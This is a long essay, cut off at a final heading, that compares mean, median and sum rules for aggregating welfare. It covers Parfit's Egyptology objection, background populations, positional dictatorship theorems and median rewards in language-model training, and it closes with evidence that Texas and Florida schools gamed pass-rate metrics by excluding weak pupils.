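When the mean is negative, adding miserable people can raise it. *Reframing Average Utilitarianism* gives the example of a world where everyone is at −10, which would be improved, by this rule, by creating people at −9. If ten people are at −10 and ten more join them at −9, the mean rises to −9.5 while the sum falls from −100 to −190. The mean can rise even if the original people become worse off. If the planner lowers all ten to −11 and adds ninety people at −9, the mean still rises from −10 to −9.2, although the ninety new people have lives they would be better off without.

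The worst result for the mean seems to me to be that filling a terrible world with people who suffer slightly less would improve it. Nobody believes this, whereas many of us accept the reply that defenders of the mean can give about mere additions, which is that we have no duty to create happy people.

### Ancient Egypt and the decision to have children

A lifetime count protects the living by keeping the dead in the average, but it also makes the value of a birth depend on how well people lived in the distant past. Suppose a couple expects to have a child with a lifetime score of 7, and the only people they know of are the five in the running example. The child would raise the mean from 6 to 6.17. Then archaeologists discover that five ancient Egyptians had lifetime scores of 9. The mean of everyone who has ever lived is now 7.5, and the same child would lower it to 7.45, so the birth now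 counts as bad instead of good.

If we maximise the mean, whether a couple should have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, even though the couple's decision doesn't affect them. Jeff McMahan raised this objection, a failure of separability, in 1981, and Parfit added the example of the Egyptians in 1984. Grill quotes Parfit as saying that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children." The same problem arises with beings who are far away in space. A participant in *Reframing Average Utilitarianism* notes that whether humanity should end its own existence would depend on whether blissfully happy aliens live in the next supercluster of galaxies.

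The sum avoids all of these problems because a child with welfare 7 adds 7 to it, regardless of who else has lived. A sum with a fixed critical level avoids them too.

### Averaging beside a large background

In practice, the people a planner cannot affect vastly outnumber those the planner can. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the mean then behaves almost exactly like a sum.

Suppose N people with a mean of c exist whatever the planner does, and the planner chooses which group to add to them. Call one possible group X, with |X| members. Write each member's score as c plus the distance from c, and let S(X) be the sum of those distances. The total welfare of everyone is then c(N + |X|) + S(X), and dividing by the number of people gives a mean of

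c + S(X)/(N + |X|).

The planner chooses between X and another group Y by comparing S(X)/(N + |X|) with S(Y)/(N + |Y|). If N is much larger than either group, the two denominators are nearly equal, so the planner chooses the group with the larger S. Since S is the sum of each person's score minus c, maximising the mean is then in effect maximising a sum with a critical level of c.

Rearranging the comparison shows how large the background must be. If S(X) is greater than S(Y), adding X gives the higher mean whenever

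N > (|X|·S(Y) − |Y|·S(X)) / (S(X) − S(Y)).

The number can be small. In a miniature version of the earlier choice, a planner can either raise ten people from 1 to 2 or leave them at 1 and create 1,000 people at 1.5. With nobody else in the world, the means are 2 and about 1.5, so the planner helps the ten. If there are also background people at score 0, S is 20 for helping the ten and 1,510 for creating the thousand, and the formula gives a threshold of about 3.4 background people. With four, the means are 1.43 and 1.49, so the planner creates the thousand.

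Real backgrounds are enormous. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, and Tarsney and Thomas estimate conservatively that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Even when they weight animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a person, the background is still around 10¹³, a thousand times the number of people alive today. They suggest its mean welfare is probably close to zero, because most wild animals die young, and perhaps slightly negative. If it is negative, an optimiser can raise the mean by adding lives that are slightly bad.

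The optimiser is also rewarded again for increasing the number of people. Tarsney and Thomas consider how much living people should sacrifice to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically shrinks the future population. In their illustration, ten billion living people have a score of 1, the risk is 50 per cent, and avoiding the catastrophe would lead to 10¹⁷ future people with a score of 2. The background population has a mean score of zero. Their results imply the following sacrifices for cutting the risk by one in a hundred million.

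| Size of background | Points each living person should give up |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000002 |
| 10¹³ | 0.00004 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.2 |

With the largest background, a planner who maximises the expected mean would sacrifice a fifth of everyone's welfare for this tiny reduction in risk, almost exactly as a planner who maximises the expected sum would.

The mean also loses much of its advantage in avoiding the repugnant conclusion. If a background population of a million people has a score of 0, adding ten people at 100 gives a mean of about 0.001, while adding ten thousand people at 0.2 gives about 0.002, so the planner prefers the ten thousand barely good lives. If the background mean is well above zero, the planner faces the sadistic conclusion instead. Tarsney and Thomas note that a sum with a fixed critical level has only one of these two problems, whereas the mean can have either, depending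 on the background.

A planner could try to avoid this problem by averaging only over future people. Tarsney and Thomas show that two planners who do this, with the same values and the same information, can work against each other. The first planner creates either one person with welfare 0, who dies before the second planner chooses, or one person with welfare −1, who will still be in the second planner's future. The second planner then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6.

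If the first planner creates the person at 0, the second ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, which gives the first planner a mean of 3. If the first creates the person at −1, the second creates the three people at 5 to dilute the bad life, for a mean of 3.5. The first planner therefore creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5, which gives a mean of 3.75 for the first planner and 5 for the second.

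### Adding up the averages of each generation

Grill proposes a different way to keep ancient Egypt out of the calculation, which is to group people by birth year, take the mean lifetime score for each year, and add up the means. The Egyptians then have no effect on whether a child born today raises or lowers the total. On this view, the number of people born in a given year still doesn't matter, but a longer future can be better, because each further year with a positive mean adds to the total.

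The proposal depends on grouping people by year of birth. Suppose we instead counted people in every year they were alive. Two people live for the same 80 years, one with a lifetime score of 90 and the other with a score of 50. The mean is 70 in every year, and the yearly means add up to 5,600. If the second person dies at 70 with a score of 48, the mean is 69 for 70 years and 90 for the last ten, and the total rises to 5,730, so the incentive to remove low scorers returns. Grill shows that grouping people by year of death has the same flaw. Grouping by year of birth avoids it because later events can't change when someone was born.

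When yearly means are added together, a population at score 1 that lasts five billion years does as well as one at score 1,000 that lasts five million. This is the repugnant conclusion with years in place of people. An optimiser can also raise the total by rescheduling births. If 100 people at score 100 are born in each of years 1 and 3 and nobody is born in year 2, the total is 200. Delaying a single birth from year 1 to year 2 raises it to 300. Grill would reduce this effect by averaging each year with the fifteen years on either side. A point of welfare also moves the mean of a small group more than that of a large one, so an optimiser would favour helping people born in years with few births. Grill finds this implausible for people who already exist, and in the end recommends averaging only for future people with good lives.

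Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that sharing a birth year does not make strangers relevant to each other. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child had no more reason to consider her Egyptian contemporaries than we do. If animals count, averaging by birth year might also give a couple reason to delay conception and avoid a year in which cicadas hatch, so that their happy child would raise the average more.

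Their main objection is a case with three people, in which one outcome is worse for all of them.

| | Born in period 1 | Born in period 2 | Sum of the two means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | j at 21, k at 31 (mean 26) | i at 11 (mean 11) | 37 |
| Outcome B | k at 30 (mean 30) | i at 10, j at 20 (mean 15) | 45 |

Everyone loses a point in B, yet the total rises by 8. The gain comes from moving j, who is below the mean of the first period and above the mean of the second, so the move raises both means. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after his joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Neither of the simpler rules has this flaw, since the plain sum falls from 63 in A to 60 in B and the plain mean from 21 to 20.

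It hardly helps to reply that nobody could have been born at a different time, so that j in B is a different person from j in A. The view would then prefer a worse-off child to a better-off one even though the choice also harms everyone else. Limiting the view to future people with good lives doesn't help either, since all three could be future people with good lives. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that the problem affects any rule that adds up the means of separate groups, if the same person can belong to different groups in different outcomes. The exceptions are the plain mean, which puts everyone in one group, and the plain sum, which treats each person as a group of one.

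Economists modelling climate policy often add up each period's average welfare, partly because this makes the calculations easier. Tarsney and colleagues warn that over long timespans this method can give very different answers from either the sum or the mean, so convenience is not a good enough reason to use it.

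## Maximising the median

If five people have welfare scores of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10, the median is 5. It stays at 5 if the person at 2 rises to 4.9 or falls to −1,000, or if the person at 10 rises to a million. Changing a score affects the median only if that score is in the middle or crosses it, so a planner who maximises the median and can make only small improvements has a reason to help only the person at 5.

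A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2013) describes two lecture halls, each with 100 seats and a suitcase of cash under every seat. In the first hall, every suitcase holds $600,000. In the second, 60 suitcases hold $600,000 and 40 hold $1.6 million. The mean is $600,000 in the first hall and $1 million in the second, but the median is $600,000 in both. An optimiser that maximises the median has no reason to prefer the second hall, although 40 people there are $1 million richer and nobody is poorer.

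A large improvement for a low scorer can raise the median. Moving the person at 2 up to 6 would raise it to 6, but this takes 4 points, while moving the person at 5 up to 6 has the same effect and takes only one. If adding a point takes the same resources for everyone, the planner helps whoever is already closest to the target.

### Serving a bare majority

For five people to have a median of 10, three of them must score at least 10. Suppose the planner can transfer points freely between people but cannot push anyone below zero. The person at 5 needs 5 points and the person at 9 needs 1. The two lowest scorers have 6 points between them, so the planner takes all 6, and the scores become 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10. The sum is still 30 and the mean is still 6, but the median has risen from 5 to 10.

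The planner stops at three people because including more would leave fewer points for each. Thirty points can put three people at 10, four at 7.5 or five at 6. If n is odd and the scores add up to T, the highest possible median is T divided by (n + 1)/2, which in a large population is nearly twice the mean. Without the floor at zero, there is no highest median. Lowering the two losers to −15 each would let the other three have 20 each.

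High scorers can lose as well, because their points above the median do nothing to raise it. If the top score were 28 instead of 10, the total would be 48 and the planner would choose 0, 0, 16, 16 and 16. The richest person would lose 12 points and the two poorest would lose all their points.

Diminishing returns push a planner who maximises the sum towards equal shares, but they don't stop one who maximises the median from leaving some people with nothing. Suppose five people share 100 units of a resource and each scores √c from a share of c. Equal shares give everyone about 4.5. To get the highest median, the planner gives a third of the resource to each of three people, who then score about 5.8, and nothing to the other two. A few units would greatly improve the lives of those two, but would still leave them far below the median.

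The favoured majority consists of the people whose scores take the fewest units to raise. If a disability means that two of the five people get half as much welfare as the others from any given amount, those two get nothing. Maximising the sum would also give them far less than the others, but each would still get about 7 of the 100 units.

### Wolff's comparison with the mean

Wolff set out five problems for the mean and checked whether the median avoids them. The online repository SAS-Space dates the comparison to 2007, though that may only be the year it was added.

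The median has some intuitive appeal because the median family actually exists, while no family has the mean of 2.4 children. Wolff suggests that if we want to make the average person as happy as possible, rather than make average happiness as high as possible, we are already thinking in terms of the median.

The first problem is that maximising the mean is equivalent to maximising the sum whenever the population is fixed, so the mean offers nothing new in ordinary cases. The median avoids this problem, because the total can change without the median changing, and vice versa. Wolff counts this as an advantage, but differing from the sum is an advantage only where the sum goes wrong. In the transfer example, maximising the median gives a reason to impoverish the two lowest scorers, while maximising the sum does not.

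Wolff finds that maximising the median favours eliminating the unhappy, just as maximising the mean does. Removing people from the bottom raises both the median and the mean, and the process can continue until only the ecstatic are left. The median is easier to measure than the mean, since it requires only comparisons of who is happier than whom.

Maximising the median also does better with utility monsters, because extra points for someone already above the middle do not raise the median. To the objection that the median person could herself be a monster, Wolff replies that "the median person" means whoever is in the middle, and that raising the median a long way may require raising everyone in the top half. If the whole top half were monsters, maximising the median would favour large transfers to them, but Wolff would then call the problem victimisation.

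In the resource model, maximising the median can give a monster almost nothing. In the earlier case, a being who scores 100√c and 99 ordinary people who each score √c share 100 units. Because the number of people is even, the planner here maximises the lower of the two middle scores, so 51 people must reach the target. The being needs very little to reach it, so the best plan gives it about 0.0002 units, gives 50 ordinary people about 2 units each, and leaves the other 49 with nothing. Maximising the sum would give the being 99 units.

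Those 49 people illustrate the last problem, victimisation, on which Wolff thinks the median is far worse than the mean. Maximising the median justifies any loss to people below the median person in exchange for any gain to that person, however trivial. Wolff writes of the person just below the middle, "They can go hang!" Suppose a planner can raise the median person from 5 to 6 by taking a total of 5 points from the two people at the bottom. This would lower the mean from 6 to 5.2, so a planner maximising the mean would refuse, but one maximising the median would accept.

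Raising the median can leave most people worse off. If the scores change from 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 to 0, 0, 6, 6 and 6, the median rises from 5 to 6, but one person gains and four lose. Wolff mistakenly credits the median with one safeguard, that a majority must benefit from any sacrifice, on the grounds that raising the median means raising everyone above it. A majority must end up at or above the new median, but most of them may have been better off before.

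Wolff concludes that the median "deserves its neglect." On this account, its advantages and flaws both arise because it depends only on the welfare of the person in the middle.

Wolff also tries the mode, the most common score. Hardly any two people are exactly equally happy, so the planner first has to sort people into bands such as "anxious", "contented" and "cheerful", and then make the most common band as high as possible. Wolff notes that this limits victimisation, because pushing too many people into one low band would make that band the most common. But an optimiser could get round this by spreading the losers across several low bands. With four people cheerful, three anxious and three miserable, the mode is "cheerful" although six of the ten are doing badly, whereas maximising the median would require the planner to look after half.

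### Removing and adding people

If only living people count, removing the person at 2 raises the median from 5 to 7, the midpoint of 5 and 9. Removing the person at 4 has the same effect. An optimiser maximising the mean gains most by removing the worst-off person, but one maximising the median gains equally from removing anyone below the median, so it will choose whoever is easiest to remove.

Adding people can also raise the median. If two newcomers at 9 join, the scores become 2, 4, 5, 9, 9, 9 and 10, and the median rises from 5 to 9 without any of the original five being better off. Two newcomers at 900 would also raise it only to 9. A planner could therefore raise a town's median by attracting a few prosperous residents, and would have no reason to prefer much richer ones.

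Keeping the dead in the calculation protects people much less under the median than under the mean. In the earlier example of the woman killed before she could reach a lifetime score of 7, her death lowers the mean, but the median stays at 8, the score of the other four people. If her death frees resources that raise three of the others by 0.1 points each, the median rises to 8.1, so an optimiser would kill her for a total gain of 0.3 points. An optimiser maximising the mean would kill her only if the others gained more than 3 points between them. A fixed roster has the same weakness, since it also keeps her in the count at a score that doesn't affect the median.

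The median avoids the repugnant conclusion, because a population whose members all score 0.1 has a median of 0.1 however large it is. But its treatment of terrible lives is hard to accept. If ten people score 10, adding ten people at 5, whose lives are good, lowers the median to 7.5, while adding nine people at −1,000 leaves it at 10. This is a more severe form of the sadistic conclusion than the mean produces, because the mean at least falls when someone suffers, and falls further the worse the suffering is.

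The median also fails separability, since whether a newcomer raises it depends on how well everyone else lives. As Tarsney and Thomas showed, a large enough background of unaffected people makes the mean behave like a sum. With the median, it produces a head count instead. Suppose a newcomers are above the background median, b are below it, and there are d background people per point of score near the middle. If the newcomers are few and not too close to the middle, the median changes by about

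(a − b)/(2d).

For example, let 1,001 background people have scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02, up to 10, so that the median is 5 and d is 100. Two newcomers at 6 raise the median to 5.01. Adding a third at −1,000 lowers it to 5.005, which is still higher than if none of the three had existed. An optimiser that had to create all three or none would create them, because the two lives slightly above the middle outnumber the one life of torment.

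### Why one rank decides

The median belongs to a family of rules that compare options only by the welfare of the person at one fixed position in the order from worst off to best off. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) calls these rules strong positional dictatorships. The "dictator" is a position, which different people may hold in different options. If the position is the lowest, the rule is maximin, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

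A planner who knows only who is better off than whom has few alternatives to this family. The result goes back to Gevers (1979), in *On Interpersonal Comparability and Social Welfare Orderings*, and to work that Kevin Roberts published in 1980. Blackorby and Bossert state it for a fixed population and for rankings that depend only on people's scores. It has four conditions:

- Swapping scores between people makes no difference.
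- If everyone is better off in x than in y, x ranks higher.
- Tiny changes in scores do not produce sudden reversals in the ranking.
- Applying the same increasing transformation to every score, such as taking square roots of positive scores, does not change the ranking.

The rules that meet all four conditions are exactly those in which one fixed rank decides.

An example with two people shows why. Suppose a planner thinks that scores of 4 and 9 are as good as scores of 5 and 8, so that one person's gain balances the other's loss. Under the fourth condition, this judgement must stay the same if we stretch or squeeze the scale without changing the order of the scores. If we raise only the 5 to 7, the planner must think 4 and 9 as good as 7 and 8. If we instead lower only the 8 to 6, the planner must think 4 and 9 as good as 5 and 6. Then 7 and 8 must be as good as 5 and 6, although both people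 are better off with 7 and 8. That breaks the second condition, so the gain and the loss can never balance.

The planner must therefore decide by either the lower rank or the higher one. Whenever the two ranks conflict, one option has the lowest and highest of the four numbers and the other has the two in between, as with 4 and 9 against 5 and 8. An increasing transformation can turn any such conflict into any other, so the planner has to resolve all of them the same way. The third condition also rules out using the other rank to break ties. If the planner used the higher rank to break ties, 4 and 9 would beat 4 and 8, but lowering the 4 in the first pair by any amount would reverse the ranking.

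For five people there are five such rules, one for each rank. In the first section's alternative to the running example, the scores are 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6. The rules for the lowest, second-lowest and middle ranks favour this alternative, while those for the top two ranks favour the original. If the alternative is instead 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10, the median still ranks it higher, but the rules for the two lower ranks favour the original. Maximin, for example, ranks the original higher because its lowest score is 2 instead of 0.

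Choosing between the ranks requires a further condition. Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that if people with lower welfare must get at least as much weight as people with higher welfare, only the lowest rank remains. The median fails this requirement because lowering the person at 4 to 1 while raising the person at 5 to 8 increases the median by 3 points, even though the worse-off of the two is harmed. Blackorby and Bossert use a weaker condition, that there must be at least one case in which narrowing the gap between two people does not make things worse. Every rule in the family meets this condition except the one that maximises the welfare of the best-off person.

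Given the theorem, Wolff's complaint applies to the whole family of rules, maximin included, because each is indifferent to everyone outside one position. Blackorby and Bossert note that none of these rules always counts it as an improvement when somebody gains and nobody loses. To avoid this indifference without giving up the other conditions, a planner needs some information about how much people gain and lose. Roberts distinguishes between information that is meaningless and information that is merely unavailable. If it is only unavailable, the planner can estimate it, and a rough estimate of how much the person at 2 would gain seems a better basis for policy than a rule under which her gain cannot matter.

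### Errors and exaggerated reports

The median is insensitive to extreme scores, which is useful when the scores may be wrong. If a clerk types 100 instead of 10 for the best-off of the five people, the mean rises from 6 to 24, but the median stays at 5. As long as fewer than half of the scores are wrong, the median stays within the range of the correct ones, however large the errors.

Using the median can also remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose five residents must decide how many hours a day to run a shared heating system, and their ideal numbers are 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10. Each resident likes an outcome less the further it is from her ideal in either direction, which economists call single-peaked preferences. If the building uses the mean of the reports, honest residents get 6 hours, but the one who wants 10 can report 24 and get 8.8. If it uses the median, honest residents get 5 hours.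 The resident who wants 10 cannot raise this by reporting a higher number, and reporting a number below 5 would lower it.

*Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014) restates a theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin about three requirements that seem reasonable for such a decision: the rule treats everyone alike, it never picks an outcome when everyone prefers another, and nobody can gain by misreporting. When preferences are single-peaked, the rules that meet all three are exactly those that take the median of the n reported ideals together with n − 1 numbers fixed in advance.

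With five residents there are four fixed numbers, and their values determine the rule. Two at 0 and two at 24 cancel out and leave the ordinary median. Four at 0 give the lowest reported ideal, and other mixtures of 0 and 24 give the other ranks. Four at 6 make 6 hours the default, which changes only if all five residents want more or all five want less.

Moulin's theorem is about choosing a point on a line when people report where they would like it to be. It does not apply to a planner who collects welfare scores and picks the option with the highest median, because people care about their own scores and not about how close the median is to them. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol would have these scores:

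| | Alice | Bob | Carol | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Option Y | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Option Y if Carol reports 0 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If everybody reports honestly, the planner chooses Y. Carol prefers X, so she says that Y would be terrible for her, and the planner chooses X. She gains 2 points by lying. Maximising the median therefore doesn't make everybody honest, but it has an advantage over maximising the sum because it limits what Carol can achieve by exaggerating. Once her report for Y is below Bob's, a bigger lie has no further effect, whereas under the sum every extra point of exaggeration lowers Y's total.

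The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest scores are, which protects a planner from a typing error but also hides how badly off someone is whose life really is at −1,000. If five thermometers in one room read 2, 4, 5, 9 and 1,000, it makes sense to ignore how extreme the last reading is, because they are all measuring the same thing. Five people's scores measure different lives, so an extreme one may be accurate.

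### The median as a reward in machine learning

Researchers who train language models face a similar choice when they combine several scores into one reward. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) used judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo to train separate models to score responses on twelve principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness. Williams then combined the scores in several ways, including a weighted sum, the minimum, a low quantile, a product and the median, and trained another model with the result as its reward. Williams expected the median to be more robust to outliers than the average, but to leave no control over how much each principle counts.

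The choice of rule made no visible difference. Williams trained versions of GPT-2-medium with the different rewards and used GPT-4-Turbo to compare their responses. All the combinations beat training with a single judge, but Williams found the differences between them "indistinguishable from noise". The rules also predicted human preferences about equally well. Williams adds that Bakker and colleagues reported something similar in 2022 on a rather different task, using a model to find statements that people with diverse views could agree on.

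This is weak evidence about populations. Williams combined principles rather than people, and the models were small and already old in 2024. Some of the principles were also fairly strongly correlated, and when scores rise and fall together, most aggregation rules rank the options alike. The median is harmful when a majority can gain at a minority's expense, which seldom happens when a response that is good by one principle tends to be good by the others. In theory, when the reward is the median of twelve scores, the lowest five can fall by any amount without affecting it, so a response could be extremely toxic and still score well.

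### Combining the median with the sum

Using both measures is appealing because the sum is sensitive to everyone's welfare and the median avoids the repugnant conclusion. One proposal, called "balance utilitarianism", classes an action as good if it raises both the sum and the median, suboptimal if it raises only one, and bad if it lowers both.

One critic objects that the proposal leaves out the hard part, which is how to trade off the median against the sum when no option raises both. For example, adding people whose lives are worth living but below the median raises the sum but not the median. The critic also points to the impossibility theorems of the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that any rule that avoids the repugnant conclusion has other serious drawbacks. A vague proposal has such drawbacks too, even if it is not yet clear which ones.

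The critic then gives a counterexample that works even without a rate of exchange. Alice is alone in her universe and very happy, with a welfare score of 10. Button A raises her score to 11. Button B raises it to an astronomically high number and creates a vast number of people, each as happy as Alice was at first except for a pinprick. Button A raises both the sum and the median, so it is good. Button B lowers the median very slightly, so it is only suboptimal, although it is far better for Alice and everyone it creates has an excellent life. Even if B only raises Alice to 1,000 and creates two people at 9.9, the median falls from 10 to 9.9 and the proposal still favours A.

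Like the median, the proposal also violates separability. In the critic's example, if a large population of happier beings lived near Alpha Centauri, no human birth would count as good under the proposal.

Considering the sum as well as the median doesn't protect the people at the bottom either. Suppose a policy changes five people's welfare from 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 to 0, 0, 10, 10 and 11. The policy counts as good because the sum rises from 30 to 31 and the median from 5 to 10, but the two poorest people fall to zero. An exact formula, such as the sum plus some multiple of the median, doesn't solve this. If welfare can be transferred without loss, transfers keep the sum at 30, so any positive weight on the median makes the planner choose 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10.

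## What schools and hospitals do when scored by an aggregate

Since the 1990s, American states have published pass rates for schools and death rates for hospitals, often with penalties for bad results. A school or hospital can improve its figure by teaching or treating people better, or by changing who is counted. Several studies measure how often schools and hospitals change who is counted.

This evidence bears only indirectly on welfare. A test score records what a pupil could do on one day, and survival rates after an operation omit how well patients live. Schools and hospitals are also weak optimisers, because laws, budgets and professional rules constrain them, and most teachers and surgeons care about more than their ratings. If they still respond to a bad incentive, a less constrained optimiser would probably respond more strongly.

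### Taking low scorers out of the test

A pass rate is a mean in which every pass scores 1 and every fail scores 0. Removing anyone below the mean raises the mean, so a school can raise its pass rate by not testing pupils who would fail. If 60 of 100 pupils would pass and the school keeps 20 of the other 40 out of the test, its pass rate rises from 60 to 75 per cent.

In 1996–97 Florida began to evaluate schools by a new test, the FCAT. The scores of pupils with most kinds of disability did not count, so a school could protect its result by classifying a weak pupil as disabled. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) followed pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large counties from 1991 to 1999, and compared each pupil with herself in other years. After the test began, a pupil was 5.6 percentage points more likely to be classified as having an exempt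 disability. Over the whole period, an average of 8.9 per cent of pupils were classified this way.

That estimate is probably too high. The share of pupils with an exempt disability was already rising, from 7.3 per cent in 1991–92 to 8.8 per cent in 1995–96, and reached only 10.8 per cent by 1998–99. Once Figlio and Getzler allow for a steady upward trend, the estimate for better-off pupils falls from 3.6 points to 1.0. But the effect on pupils poor enough to get free school lunches is still almost 4 points larger than on better-off pupils. In the two counties with the most data on test scores, that gap shrinks to 1.6 points when they allow separate trends for poor and better-off pupils. The increase was also larger among pupils with low maths scores the year before.

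Fourth grade was the first year in which a pupil's score counted for the school. Among poor pupils who reached third grade without an exempt disability, the share who acquired one by fourth grade rose from 3.3 to 3.8 per cent after the test began. The other elementary grades showed no significant change, and neither did better-off pupils in any of these grades. The increase is small, but its timing suggests that schools were responding to the incentive.

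Texas began rating its schools by pass rates in 1993, and supporters called the results the "Texas miracle". Deming, Cohodes and colleagues report in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* that the share of pupils who passed the tenth-grade maths exam rose from 57 to 78 per cent in six years. Part of the increase came from changes in who took the test. A school's rating jumped when its pass rate crossed a threshold, so schools near a threshold had more to gain from exempting weak pupils. The economists Julie Cullen and Randall Reback found that these schools were more likely to increase exemptions. Choi objects in *Included To Be Excluded* that the effects were moderate, and that the number of exemptions did not follow the incentive in the same way.

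Texas high schools could also keep weak pupils from reaching tenth grade, when the exam took place. *Accountability Texas-style* (Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond, 2008) found that tenth-grade scores and school ratings rose as more ninth-graders repeated the year or disappeared from school. This is only a correlation, and schools with rising scores may have differed in other ways. In elementary schools, the study found that low achievers were especially likely to miss the state test, and that gains on the state test did not appear on another test that had no consequences for schools.

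A Virginia school superintendent said of the state's exams that it was "to the school's advantage to drop slow learners and borderline students". In England this practice is called off-rolling. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, defines it as removing a pupil from the roll without a formal permanent exclusion, mainly in the school's interests.

### Counting the pupils schools left out

The obvious remedy is to count everyone, and Texas tried part of this in 1999. Until then, school ratings had excluded the scores of pupils in special education, who were about 14 per cent of all pupils. From 1999 their scores counted if they took the test, but schools still had wide discretion to exempt them.

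Choi compares schools that had many pupils in special education before the reform with schools that had few, because those with many had more to lose. For every additional 10 percentage points of pupils in special education, the share of these pupils who took the reading test fell by a further 7.3 points, and the share who took the maths test by a further 7.0. The schools mostly exempted the weakest pupils. Choi calculates that at an average school, a special-education pupil in the bottom quarter by past scores became 36 per cent less likely to take the test, compared with 2 per cent for one in the top quarter.

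After the reform, average scores among the special-education pupils who still took the tests rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation for every 10 points of special-education share. The average rose because the lowest scorers were no longer included in it. Choi found no improvement when comparing the same pupils over time.

In 2001 Texas banned most exemptions for these pupils but introduced an alternative test for them that did not count towards the rating. Schools moved weak pupils to the alternative test, so the ban had little effect.

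Choi also finds that for every 10 percentage points of special-education share, pupils in special education became 0.7 percentage points less likely to finish high school and 1.2 percentage points less likely to have a job in their late twenties. These estimates are less reliable than those for test-taking, since schools with many such pupils may have changed in other ways after 1999. Still, a reform meant to make schools pay attention to these pupils seems to have left them worse off, because including them could lower a school's score and schools could easily leave them out.

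### When a pass rate helps weak pupils

The same rating system helped some weak pupils a good deal. Deming and colleagues followed pupils who started high school in Texas between 1995 and 1999 to age 25. The pass rate a school needed to avoid the lowest rating rose by five points a year, from 25 per cent in 1995 to 50 per cent in 2000, so a school could be safe one year and at risk the next. The study compares year groups at the same school that faced different levels of risk. It counts every pupil under the first high school she attended, as a fixed roster would, so a school cannot improve its results in the study by removing pupils.

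The table shows the effects on pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade.

| | School at risk of the lowest rating | School close to a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths exam on time | +4.7 points | no clear change |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

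Neither kind of pressure helped pupils who had passed their eighth-grade exams much. Deming and colleagues report what they call strong suggestive evidence that schools close to a high rating harmed weak pupils by classifying them as eligible for special education. Schools at risk of the lowest rating seem to have taught weak pupils more, since their pupils also earned more maths credits, including in subjects beyond tenth-grade level.

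Part of the difference may arise because removing pupils who would fail looks better, compared with teaching them, as the required pass rate rises. Suppose 20 of a school's 100 pupils would pass and the school needs a pass rate of 25 per cent. It can teach five more pupils enough to pass, or remove 20 who would fail. If 76 would pass and the school needs 80 per cent, it can teach four more or remove five. In general, if the required rate is t, getting one more pupil to pass has the same effect as removing 1/t pupils who would fail, which is four pupils at 25 per cent and 1.25 at 80 per cent.

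### Pupils near the pass mark

A pass rate also affects how schools treat the pupils who do take the test. If the pass mark is 60, raising one pupil's score from 20 to 50 leaves the pass rate unchanged, while raising another's from 59 to 60 increases it. A school with limited teaching time has a reason to spend it on the second pupil.

*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found this pattern in Chicago, which began holding schools to account for test results in 1996 and came under a similar federal law, No Child Left Behind, in 2002. The study compared pupils who took an exam under the new rules with pupils who had taken the same exam when less depended on it. Both reforms produced notable gains in reading and maths for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for the weakest.

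The Texas results are consistent with this, even though the pupils who gained there had already failed an exam. Which pupils a school has reason to help depends on how hard the test is, and the Texas exam was fairly easy, with maths at roughly an eighth-grade level. Of the pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam, 40 per cent passed the tenth-grade maths exam at the first attempt, compared with over 90 per cent of those who had passed it. So the weaker pupils in Texas were often the ones near the pass mark.

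Pass rates are closely related to medians because, with an odd number of people, the median reaches a target exactly when a majority does. If five pupils score 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 and the pass mark is 6, two of them pass and the median is 5. Raising the middle pupil's score to 6 gives the school a majority of passes and a median of 6. So when Texas required 50 per cent to pass, a school with an odd number of test-takers met the requirement exactly when its median pupil passed. The earlier requirement of 25 per cent depended in the same way on the pupil a quarter of the way down from the top.

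Texas limited the neglect this allows by applying the same requirement separately to white, Black, Hispanic and economically disadvantaged pupils, if the group was large enough. A school's rating depended on its worst result in any group and subject. A school that ignored a whole group therefore risked a lower rating, but the lowest scorers within each group still had no effect on whether the group met the requirement.

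A pass rate has a fixed target, unlike a median. Once enough pupils have passed, the school has no further reason to help the middle pupil. But if the school is ranked by its median score, it can always gain by raising that score, and it may compete with other schools to do so.

*U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools partly by the median admission test score of their new students. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed law school staff and found that schools deliberately managed this median. One method was to admit applicants with low scores to part-time programmes, which the ranking did not count at the time. *U.S. News* later began to count part-time students, which made this method much less useful. The law professors William Henderson and Andrew Morriss also examined how schools competed over these scores.

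Even when the ranking counts everyone, a school can ignore how far below the median its weakest students are. The ranking uses the median of students' earlier grades as well as their median test score, and a school can raise the two medians with different people. In a class of 101, it needs 51 students with high test scores and 51 with high grades, so only one student has to have both. The evidence on law schools is weaker than the evidence on Texas because it describes what the schools do but doesn't estimate how much applicants lose.

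### Choosing whom to operate on

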